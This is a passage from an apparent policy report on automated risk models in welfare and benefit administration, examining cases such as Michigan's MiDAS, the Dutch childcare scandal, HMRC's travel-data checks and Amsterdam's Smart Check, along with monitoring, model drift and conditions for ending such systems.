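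### Explanation against trade secrecy

The Court of Justice of the EU considered how much of the calculation a person may see in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result. It cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose more, and the dispute went through the data protection authority and the Austrian courts.

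The Court held that the GDPR entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. It tied this right to the right to contest an automated decision, which she can't use without understanding the decision. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result in her own case.

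The Court held that a company claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the claimant may see. National law can't generally exclude trade secrets from the right of access, as Austrian law did. This answers the usual objection from vendors quite well, since competitors learn nothing from papers that only a judge reads. But the process is slower for the claimant, and few people will go to court over a €10 contract.

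The ruling concerns decisions that count as solely automated under Article 22, so an agency that involves an official in the process may argue that it doesn't owe such an explanation. For many high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act narrows this gap by giving people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, even when an official made the decision.

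American courts have reached a similar result through due process. Idaho set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities using a formula fitted to past spending, and at first called the formula a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge found that the formula produced arbitrary results and that people could not get the assessment papers they needed to challenge their budgets.

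### Michigan: coded rules

The best-documented failures of notice and appeal come from three different types of benefit system, and only the Dutch one included a model fitted to past cases. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases automatically. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the system cost $47 million and that the agency also ran it on claims from the previous six years.

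MiDAS seems to have worked mainly by coded rules that compared claimants' statements with employers' records. A federal appeals court described the claimants' account of the system in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a suit against contractors and officials. According to the claimants, MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job appeared to have earned wages while claiming benefits. It sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked, and recorded fraud if the person did not answer within ten days. On this account, the process lacked most of what Goldberg requires, since people were unlikely to see the notice and could not have guessed the calculation behind it.

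*State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (Michigan Public, 2017) reports that the system had identified more than 50,000 potential frauds by August 2015, and that an initial state review found a 93% error rate. InsuranceNewsNet applies that rate only to findings that no human had reviewed, which is probably the right reading. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, but a news report in the AI Incident Database uses 40,000 for everyone accused by computer. If 93% of those accusations were wrong, about 37,000 people were innocent.

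Michigan took pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process from people it accused of unemployment fraud, according to the state Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). They sued in 2015. After a separate settlement in 2017, David Blanchard, a lawyer for claimants, expected reversals for more than 35,000 people, many with refunds. The state argued that it owed no compensation until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in the summer of 2022. That October it agreed to pay $20 million, though not everyone wrongly accused could share in it (Michigan Public, 2022). The agreement received final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. In August 2024, the University of Michigan's Ford School put the claimants' wait at nearly nine years.

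More than 3,000 people share the $20 million settlement, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* by Pitt Law, which represented them. That averages at most about $6,700 each, before any legal fees. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, their lawyer said all of them would recover more than they had lost. Even so, they had gone without their money for years. People whose assets the state first seized before 9 March 2015 got nothing from this settlement. The agency planned to spend $78 million on replacing MiDAS, almost four times the settlement.

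### The Netherlands: a fitted model under a harsh law

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents pay part of the cost themselves. For years the authority read the law as all or nothing. If a family received €9,000 and could prove all but €200 of its own contribution, the authority could demand the whole €9,000 back. The country's highest administrative court upheld this rule, which involved no predictive model, until October 2019.

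From 2013, the tax authority also used a risk model, trained on past applications, to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why the model had picked them. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. The model affected who was checked and made checks more likely for foreigners, but the rule that a missing receipt should cost a family a year's benefit did not come from the model.

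Officials caused much of the harm themselves. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to more than 200 families without first examining each family's claim. It did so because it suspected the childminding agency they used, not because of the model's scores. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused them an affordable repayment plan. Parents who asked for their files in 2019 got pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

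Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee called its report of December 2020 *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. Appeal had given parents little protection because the courts applied the same harsh rule. With an explanation of the risk score, they would have known why an official opened their file, but they would still have owed the money.

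People often cite the scandal as a warning about algorithms in government. It is good evidence against using nationality to choose whom to check, but weaker evidence against prediction, because families with trivial errors would have faced the same ruinous demands even if the model had been perfectly accurate.

### Britain: matched travel records

HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the United Kingdom. In 2024 it began comparing claims with airline passenger records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry, and investigating people who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. This is data matching, which checks records for something that has already happened and does not involve fitting a model.

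The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes known faults in the records. The records included people who had booked a flight and then cancelled it. Anyone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and over the land border seemed never to have returned. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore first checked HMRC's own payroll records for signs of continuing work, and removed the 12% of matches where they found them.

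When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped this first check because its temporary staff were not experienced enough to do it. It stopped each family's payment as soon as it opened an enquiry, and gave the claimant a month to prove residence. Travellers to most of Europe got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal document that lists "prompting customers to contact us" as one purpose of stopping the money.

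HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants in about three months. It told the National Audit Office that this was not automated decision-making, because staff opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. A right that applies only to automated decisions might therefore not have helped the claimants.

After complaints in October, HMRC apologised, stopped opening enquiries and let people confirm by phone that they lived in the country. It also brought back a simpler payroll check, and by mid-November it had automatically restarted 5,327 payments to families for whom it had held the evidence all along.

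The latest official figures come from a letter of 2 September 2026 to a parliamentary committee by HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026).

| Date | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

About 61% of the families were therefore eligible. In Northern Ireland it was 744 of 826, or 90%. Both main columns may contain mistakes. The number found ineligible rose by 8,600 between December and February. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that Marks said in January that the people in the 5,600 open cases had not replied and that HMRC was treating them as having left the country. Some may have missed the letters. The number found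 ineligible has fallen slightly since March as people asked HMRC to look again. The National Audit Office also thinks that confirming eligibility by telephone probably lowered the standard of proof, so some of the 14,400 families counted as eligible may not have been.

HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but couldn't tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. It had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible families by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. At the 2026–27 rate, a family with one child goes without £216 if its payments stop for eight weeks. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC cites the low total as a sign that few claimants had serious complaints, but claimants had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress.

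### Whose savings appeals use up

Wang and colleagues treat the cost of proper appeals as an objection to predictive systems. An official who has already bought such a system may instead treat that cost as a reason to drop the appeals.

The invented agency's budget shows why that is tempting. If the agency stops payment on all 5,000 flags, it recovers €1.2 million. If it first offers every flagged claimant a hearing, at €150 each, and all of them accept, it spends €750,000 and keeps €450,000. The hearings use up more than 60% of the agency's savings. But the €1.2 million leaves out the costs the agency shifts to households it wrongly cuts off, and including them turns the gain into the €320,000 loss calculated earlier. With accurate hearings, the system gains €450,000, less whatever it costs claimants to attend.

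If a fair hearing cost €250, the system would lose €50,000 a year even if every mistake were corrected. The agency should then no longer stop payments because of these flags, since doing so without hearings would cause even more harm. The agency could also replace hearings with the ordinary €50 review, which would bring in more, provided that examiners have time to do it properly and payments continue until they finish.

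The objection has more force where many of the flagged people are ineligible, because each week of delay then costs public money, some of which will never be recovered. In the British case, giving every family four weeks to reply before stopping payments would have meant paying another four weeks of benefit to all 9,300 people found ineligible. At 2026–27 rates, and with the national average of 1.7 children per family, that would have cost roughly £1.5 million, or about 2.5% of the £60 million HMRC says the exercise saved.

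HMRC now does this. Between March and late July 2026 it opened almost 4,100 new enquiries under the revised process. It had closed about 650 of them and found the claimant ineligible in almost half, compared with 39% in the first round. The easiest cases may have closed first, so the share could change. Marks expects lower savings over five years than the £350 million originally estimated, and HMRC is looking for ways to limit the loss. His letter doesn't separate the effect of fairer treatment from that of better selection and slower expansion.

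The same question will soon arise on a larger scale. In October 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that banks would begin to flag benefit accounts that suggest undeclared savings or a long stay abroad. The department promises that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing. This assurance helps claimants most if their payments continue while somebody checks.

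Dedyaev argues that an effective appeal procedure makes an agency bear part of the cost of its own errors. But it does so only for people who appeal, and in Michigan and Britain many never answered the first letter. An agency could pay the others without requiring an appeal. If HMRC had owed £50 to each of the 14,400 eligible families whose payments it stopped, it would have paid £720,000, or 1.2% of the £60 million. It would also have had a reason to find staff who could read payroll records before it sent the first letter.

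## Checking a running system and ending it

HMRC included a payroll check when it piloted its child benefit checks but dropped it from the full scheme, so it launched a version it had never tested. An agency can avoid this by testing a system in stages, each affecting more people than the last, and going back a stage whenever something important changes.

### From a silent trial to full use

In a silent trial, engineers run the model on new claims but nobody acts on the scores. The invented agency receives about 8,300 claims a month and expects to flag 5% of them, or about 420. If the model flags 900, either the new claims differ from the old records or someone has filled in a field incorrectly, and the engineers can find out which before any claimant gets a letter. If examiners also review a random sample of claims at every level of score, the agency learns whether one in ten claims with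 a score of 10% is still wrong. A silent trial can't show how examiners will use the scores or how claimants will react.

The agency can learn about both from a limited pilot that uses the model for some randomly chosen claims and the old method for others. It needs the comparison group because other things change at the same time. In 2017, New Jersey nearly abolished cash bail and also began requiring judges to consider a risk score, so comparing jail numbers before and after can't separate the tool's effect from that of the bail reform. Liu and colleagues find this difficulty throughout research on such tools.

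Pilots are bad at detecting rare harms. If one flagged claimant in 10,000 loses her home because of a mistake, a pilot with 2,000 flags has only an 18% chance of including such a case. Staff in a pilot may also take more care than they will in the third year of routine use.

At launch, the agency can reserve some of its reviews, say 500 of 5,000, for claims that examiners choose without seeing the scores. To make room, it skips the 500 flagged claims with the lowest scores. Only slightly more than 6% of those are wrong, so if 8% of the examiners' choices are wrong, the agency finds no fewer wrong claims overall. It can then see whether the model keeps its advantage over the examiners in full use. But 500 reviews are too few to detect a small change quickly, and examiners who spend most of the week on flagged claims may start to choose similar ones.

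Routine monitoring then continues as long as the system runs. Each month, staff count flags, blank fields, flagged claims that prove wrong, flags that examiners clear, and complaints, and they break the figures down by group. Staff can detect a broken data feed within days this way, but not errors in claims that nobody opens.

### How a model goes stale

If X stands for a claim's recorded features and Y for whether it is wrong, the pattern in the records has two parts:

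P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

P(X) describes who is claiming, and P(Y | X) is the chance of an error for claims with given features. The model estimates only P(Y | X), but a change in either can cause problems.

Suppose a car factory closes and thousands of its workers claim for the first time, so P(X) changes. The model may still score them correctly, but if the old records contain few people like them, its scores are little better than guesses. Now suppose parliament lets claimants earn €400 a month instead of €200 before they must report it. Many undeclared side jobs are no longer errors, so P(Y | X) has changed, but the model still flags the people who have them. A change in recording can be just as harmful. If a new scanning contractor files payslips a week late, every new claim appears to lack one, which adds four points to each claim under the previous section's table.

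Engineers can detect a change in the inputs the same day, but they can detect a change in P(Y | X) only after examiners have reviewed enough claims. The usual remedy is to refit the model on newer records. Because of the feedback loops described earlier, these records need to include some cases that the model didn't choose. After a change in the law, there may be hardly any relevant records, and the agency may have to return to a simple rule or to its examiners' judgement for several months.

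### What flagged claims cannot show

The invented agency's better model flags 5,000 claims, including 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong ones. The other 800 are among the 95,000 unflagged claims. An agency that reviews only flagged claims will find the 1,200 but can't find the 800. Its files would look the same whether the model had missed 100 wrong claims or 8,000, although the model would have caught 92% of the wrong claims in the first case and 13% in the second.

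To find out, the agency can review 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged claims. It should expect about eight errors, since 800 in 95,000 is 0.84%. If it finds exactly eight, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 0.35% to 1.57%, or roughly 330 to 1,500 missed claims. The model therefore catches between about 44% (1,200 / 2,700) and 78% (1,200 / 1,530) of all wrong claims.

That range is wide, but without the check the agency would have no range. The check costs €50,000 in staff time and recovers about €8,000, so its net cost is about 4% of the €950,000 the agency gains from its reviews. It also burdens about 992 people whose claims are in order, which is a reason to keep these reviews short. If the agency found eight errors a year for four years and nothing changed in that time, the range would narrow to about 53% to 70%.

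The check is most useful when something changes. Suppose a new kind of error appears in 1,000 claims that the model scores as low-risk.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims among the 5,000 flagged | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 24% |
| Wrong claims among the 95,000 unflagged | 800 | 1,800 |
| Share of all wrong claims caught | 60% | 40% |
| Errors expected in a random check of 1,000 | 8 | 19 |

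An agency that looked only at flagged claims would report an unchanged success rate of 24%. A random check would probably reveal the problem within a year. It would be much less likely to reveal a rise from 800 missed claims to 1,000, because the expected number of errors would increase only from about eight to eleven.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair welfare model, and then stopped using it. The model, Smart Check, used 15 features to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could request bank statements, call applicants to a meeting or visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more invalid applications among them and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examines the code and the results. Data protection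 law barred the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests on its own computers. It could not fully reproduce some of its earlier figures.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, in what amounted to a silent trial. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

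| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare better than Dutch ones on the measure in the second row and worse on the others, much as in the dispute over COMPAS. The city chose the measure in the third row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that standard, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently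 less often than Dutch ones.

Engineers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others when they fitted the model. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the rest. They did the opposite among applications that had not deserved it. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared by the city's measure. However, the difference in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, which nobody had intended.

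From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that one would find something barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the model.

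The system probably flagged too many applications because more than half of those in its training data carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the trial, or chance may have affected the three months of results.

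The pilot had no comparison group because the model replaced all of the caseworkers' screening. If caseworkers had screened half of the applications, the city would have known whether they too were wrongly selecting more Dutch people and more women that summer. But the city handled the ending well. It had written in the Algorithm Register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, and it stopped when the results were poor.

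### Los Angeles: does the help work, or the prediction?

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a model to search records of emergency visits, psychiatric admissions, food assistance and arrests for people likely to become homeless within 18 months. Staff pick people at random from the list and call them, without waiting for them to apply. Those who enrol get a case manager for four to six months and an average of $6,469 towards rent, food, debts and other needs. The unit serves about 700 people a year, at a little over $12,000 per household.

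People on the list become homeless at nearly 3.5 times the rate of the eligible population, according to California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*. The lab, a University of California research institute, built the model and is also evaluating the programme. Its director told LAist that the people the model picks have about a one-in-four chance of becoming homeless. In test data from 2019, however, the model missed most of the people who became homeless, including 56% of those who were Black and 63% to 65% of those in other racial and ethnic groups.

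The best-known result comes from the unit's early months, before the formal trial. In *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*, Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025) followed 1,620 people whom staff tried to reach between May 2022 and February 2023. They compared the 335 who enrolled with the 1,285 who did not, adjusting for recorded differences such as age, health and past arrests.

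| Within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Used a shelter or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Any record of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% |
| Arrested and booked into jail | 8.1% | 13.9% |

The first row is the source of a widely reported 71% reduction. The second row is the programme's main measure, and that difference was not statistically significant. The third row is a reason for caution about the whole comparison, because people who enrolled had fewer arrests even before they joined. They were probably more settled in ways that the records capture only partly. Someone in the middle of an eviction may be harder to reach by telephone and more likely to become homeless. Blackwell and colleagues say they can't tell whether the programme caused the improvement. The lab's director also told LAist that 90% of participants were still housed when they finished,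 but if three in four people on the list would have avoided homelessness anyway, that figure needs a comparison group too.

A randomised trial began in February 2023. Staff contact some people chosen at random from the list and leave others alone, and researchers compare everyone in the first group with everyone in the second, whether or not they enrolled. By September 2024, 35% of those referred had enrolled, up from 21% in the early months. If help lowered the risk of homelessness by 10 percentage points for those who took it, the two groups would differ by only 3.5 points. Detecting this difference requires about eight times as many people as if everyone enrolled, because the required number is proportional to 1 / (enrolment rate)², here 1 / 0.35². The researchers wanted about 1,000 enrolments followed by 18 months of records, and they expect results in 2027. NACo County News reports that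 the county also randomises the size of the payment to learn whether an extra $2,000 makes a difference.

Without waiting for the answer, the county has put more money into the programme and is launching another for young people, according to KPBS's *A new homelessness strategy is sweeping California* (2026).

Both groups in the trial come from the model's list, so even a good result in 2027 would show only that the help works for people on that list, not that the model is a good way to choose them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 250 of every 1,000 people on the list become homeless without an offer of help and 200 with one, so the offer prevents 50 cases. Suppose also that among 1,000 people chosen by a questionnaire, 100 become homeless without an offer and 40 with one, so it prevents 60. A trial of the first group alone would count as a success, although the county would have done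 better with the questionnaire. To measure what the model adds, the county would have to choose people in both ways and offer help at random within each group.

Santa Clara County, further north, already uses a questionnaire. KPBS reports that 0.9% of the people who received help there became homeless, compared with 4.1% of similar people who did not. Nautilus' *Do Homelessness Prevention Programs Work?* (2023) describes a randomised trial in the county as the first to show that financial help prevents homelessness. Financial help can therefore work without a predictive model. That alone is not a reason for Los Angeles to drop its model, because Santa Clara helps people who apply, while the Los Angeles unit looks for people who would not. Of 10,672 people on the 2019 list, only 42 were also in other prevention programmes. The overlap is small partly because the unit excludes people who have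 recently used homelessness services. Even so, the best argument for the prediction may be that it reaches people who never ask for help.

### Why withdrawal is hard

Suppose the invented agency's model becomes outdated after five years. The examiners who used to choose claims by hand have retired or forgotten how, and the newer ones have only opened the files they were given. HMRC had the same difficulty on a smaller scale when its temporary staff could not carry out the payroll check. The 500 hand-picked reviews would have kept some skill in choosing claims within the agency, and that may matter more than the comparison they provide.

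The contract can also make a system hard to end. A vendor may own the model, store the scores and charge for leaving early. *Automating public services* (Dent, 2024) describes a British council whose supplier would not disclose why its software rated some benefit applicants high risk and others low. The council could not rely on ratings it did not understand. A council in that position would also struggle to build a replacement.

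Savings are also easier to count than harms. If the invented agency stops payments automatically, its annual report can show €1.2 million recovered, but not the larger harm to the households it cut off by mistake. A manager who proposes to end the system then has to explain how to replace the €1.2 million. Even an inaccurate figure can create this pressure. Dedyaev reports that New York's labour department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion of unemployment fraud, but could not document the figure for state auditors and refused to give them the data needed to check it.

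Dedyaev's argument that agencies drift towards control because savings are easy to count is part of a broader theory he calls an "institutional ratchet", after a wheel that turns in only one direction. As a system moves from support to control, appeals get worse and the law begins to depend on the system. Moving back requires a court, a legislature or a scandal. Dedyaev rated six American systems at fourteen points in time on features such as the quality of appeals and who bears the cost of errors. He thinks the drift can be prevented if the state bears the cost of errors, people exercise judgement before the system's output becomes a decision, no entitlement depends on the model, and outsiders evaluate it continuously. The Los Angeles system meets all four conditions and did not drift.

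The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than six cases would suggest. Only three of the six systems moved towards control, and of these only Michigan's MiDAS reversed its function. MiDAS made automated fraud findings from the year it started, which looks more like bad design than gradual drift. It is also the only example of a forced return. Dedyaev did all the rating himself, and he acknowledges that quiet changes leave fewer documents than conflicts do. The paper also wrongly describes MiDAS in one place as a product of the pandemic, although its own table dates the system to 2013.

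Two of his cases are less bleak. Washington's legislature used ordinary laws to strengthen the supportive side of a programme for young people leaving foster care twice in four years. In Allegheny County, nine years of audits, press investigations and federal scrutiny did not shift the child welfare tool towards either support or control on any of his measures, which suggests general inertia as much as a pull towards control.

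### Systems that agencies cancelled

Public bodies sometimes end systems without a court order. Dent draws on Redden and colleagues' 2022 study of cancelled systems. Hackney, a London borough, halted a pilot that predicted which families were at risk, because the information was not good enough and residents objected to how the pilot handled privacy. Bristol dropped software that rated benefit applicants for fraud risk, because it did not save staff time. Other councils dropped similar software because it wrongly rated applicants as high risk and delayed their support, or because the results did not justify the cost. West Midlands Police stopped testing a tool to predict violent offenders, partly over doubts about its data.

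Other systems ended under outside pressure. Britain's Home Office used an algorithm from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applications, partly by nationality, and dropped it when faced with legal action and protests. In February 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, which combined data from many agencies to look for likely benefit fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* notes that people hailed the judgment as the first anywhere to halt a digital welfare system on human rights grounds.

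These examples count against a strong version of Dedyaev's claim, since several cancellations were ordinary management decisions. But many of those systems were still pilots or had failed to save the agency time or money, so the agency had its own reasons to drop them. Courts and protesters seem to matter most when a system saves money by harming claimants, because the agency then has less reason to drop it. Amsterdam is a partial exception because bias contributed to its decision, although its model was also not producing better investigations. The list is also incomplete, because an agency may have quietly switched off a system without leaving a public record.

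### Stopping conditions to fix before launch

Amsterdam could stop after a three-month pilot, while its caseworkers still knew how to screen applications. An agency that wants to keep that option should write down its stopping conditions before launch, before anyone's reputation depends on the system. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, proposes that permission for high-risk systems should expire, that agencies should need new permission to use a system for another purpose, and that auditors should examine it periodically. These are a campaigner's untested proposals, but they would require somebody to justify keeping a system in use.

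The invented agency might use the following conditions. A real agency would set its own numbers and make them stricter where a flag has worse consequences.

| Finding | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| In the pilot, the model finds less than 20% more wrong payments than the best simple rule | Use the rule and don't launch the model |
| Over a year, fewer than 5% of the lowest-scoring flagged claims are wrong | Raise the cut-off, because those reviews cost more than they recover |
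| For two years, the examiners' 500 chosen claims contain as many errors as the model's 500 highest-scoring ones | End the system |
| The random check of 1,000 unflagged claims finds 17 or more errors | Suspend the model until engineers find the cause |
| Examiners clear wrong flags no more often than right ones | Stop no payment because of a flag |
| The model flags correct claimants in one group more than twice as often as in another | Publish a justification or suspend the model |
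| The law, the claim form or the method of recording changes | Return to a silent trial |
| The vendor withholds scores, outcomes or notice of an update | End the contract without a penalty |
| Three years pass | Stop, unless a body outside the agency renews permission |

The fourth condition would rarely cause a false alarm. If the model still missed 800 claims, chance alone would produce 17 or more errors in fewer than one year in a hundred.

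Someone other than the manager whose budget includes the savings should have the power to apply these conditions. The agency also needs a working way to choose claims as soon as it stops using the model. To test this, it could switch the model off for two weeks each year and have examiners choose claims by the simple rule and their own judgement. If they can't, the agency has become dependent on the model and should retrain its staff before it has to stop using it.
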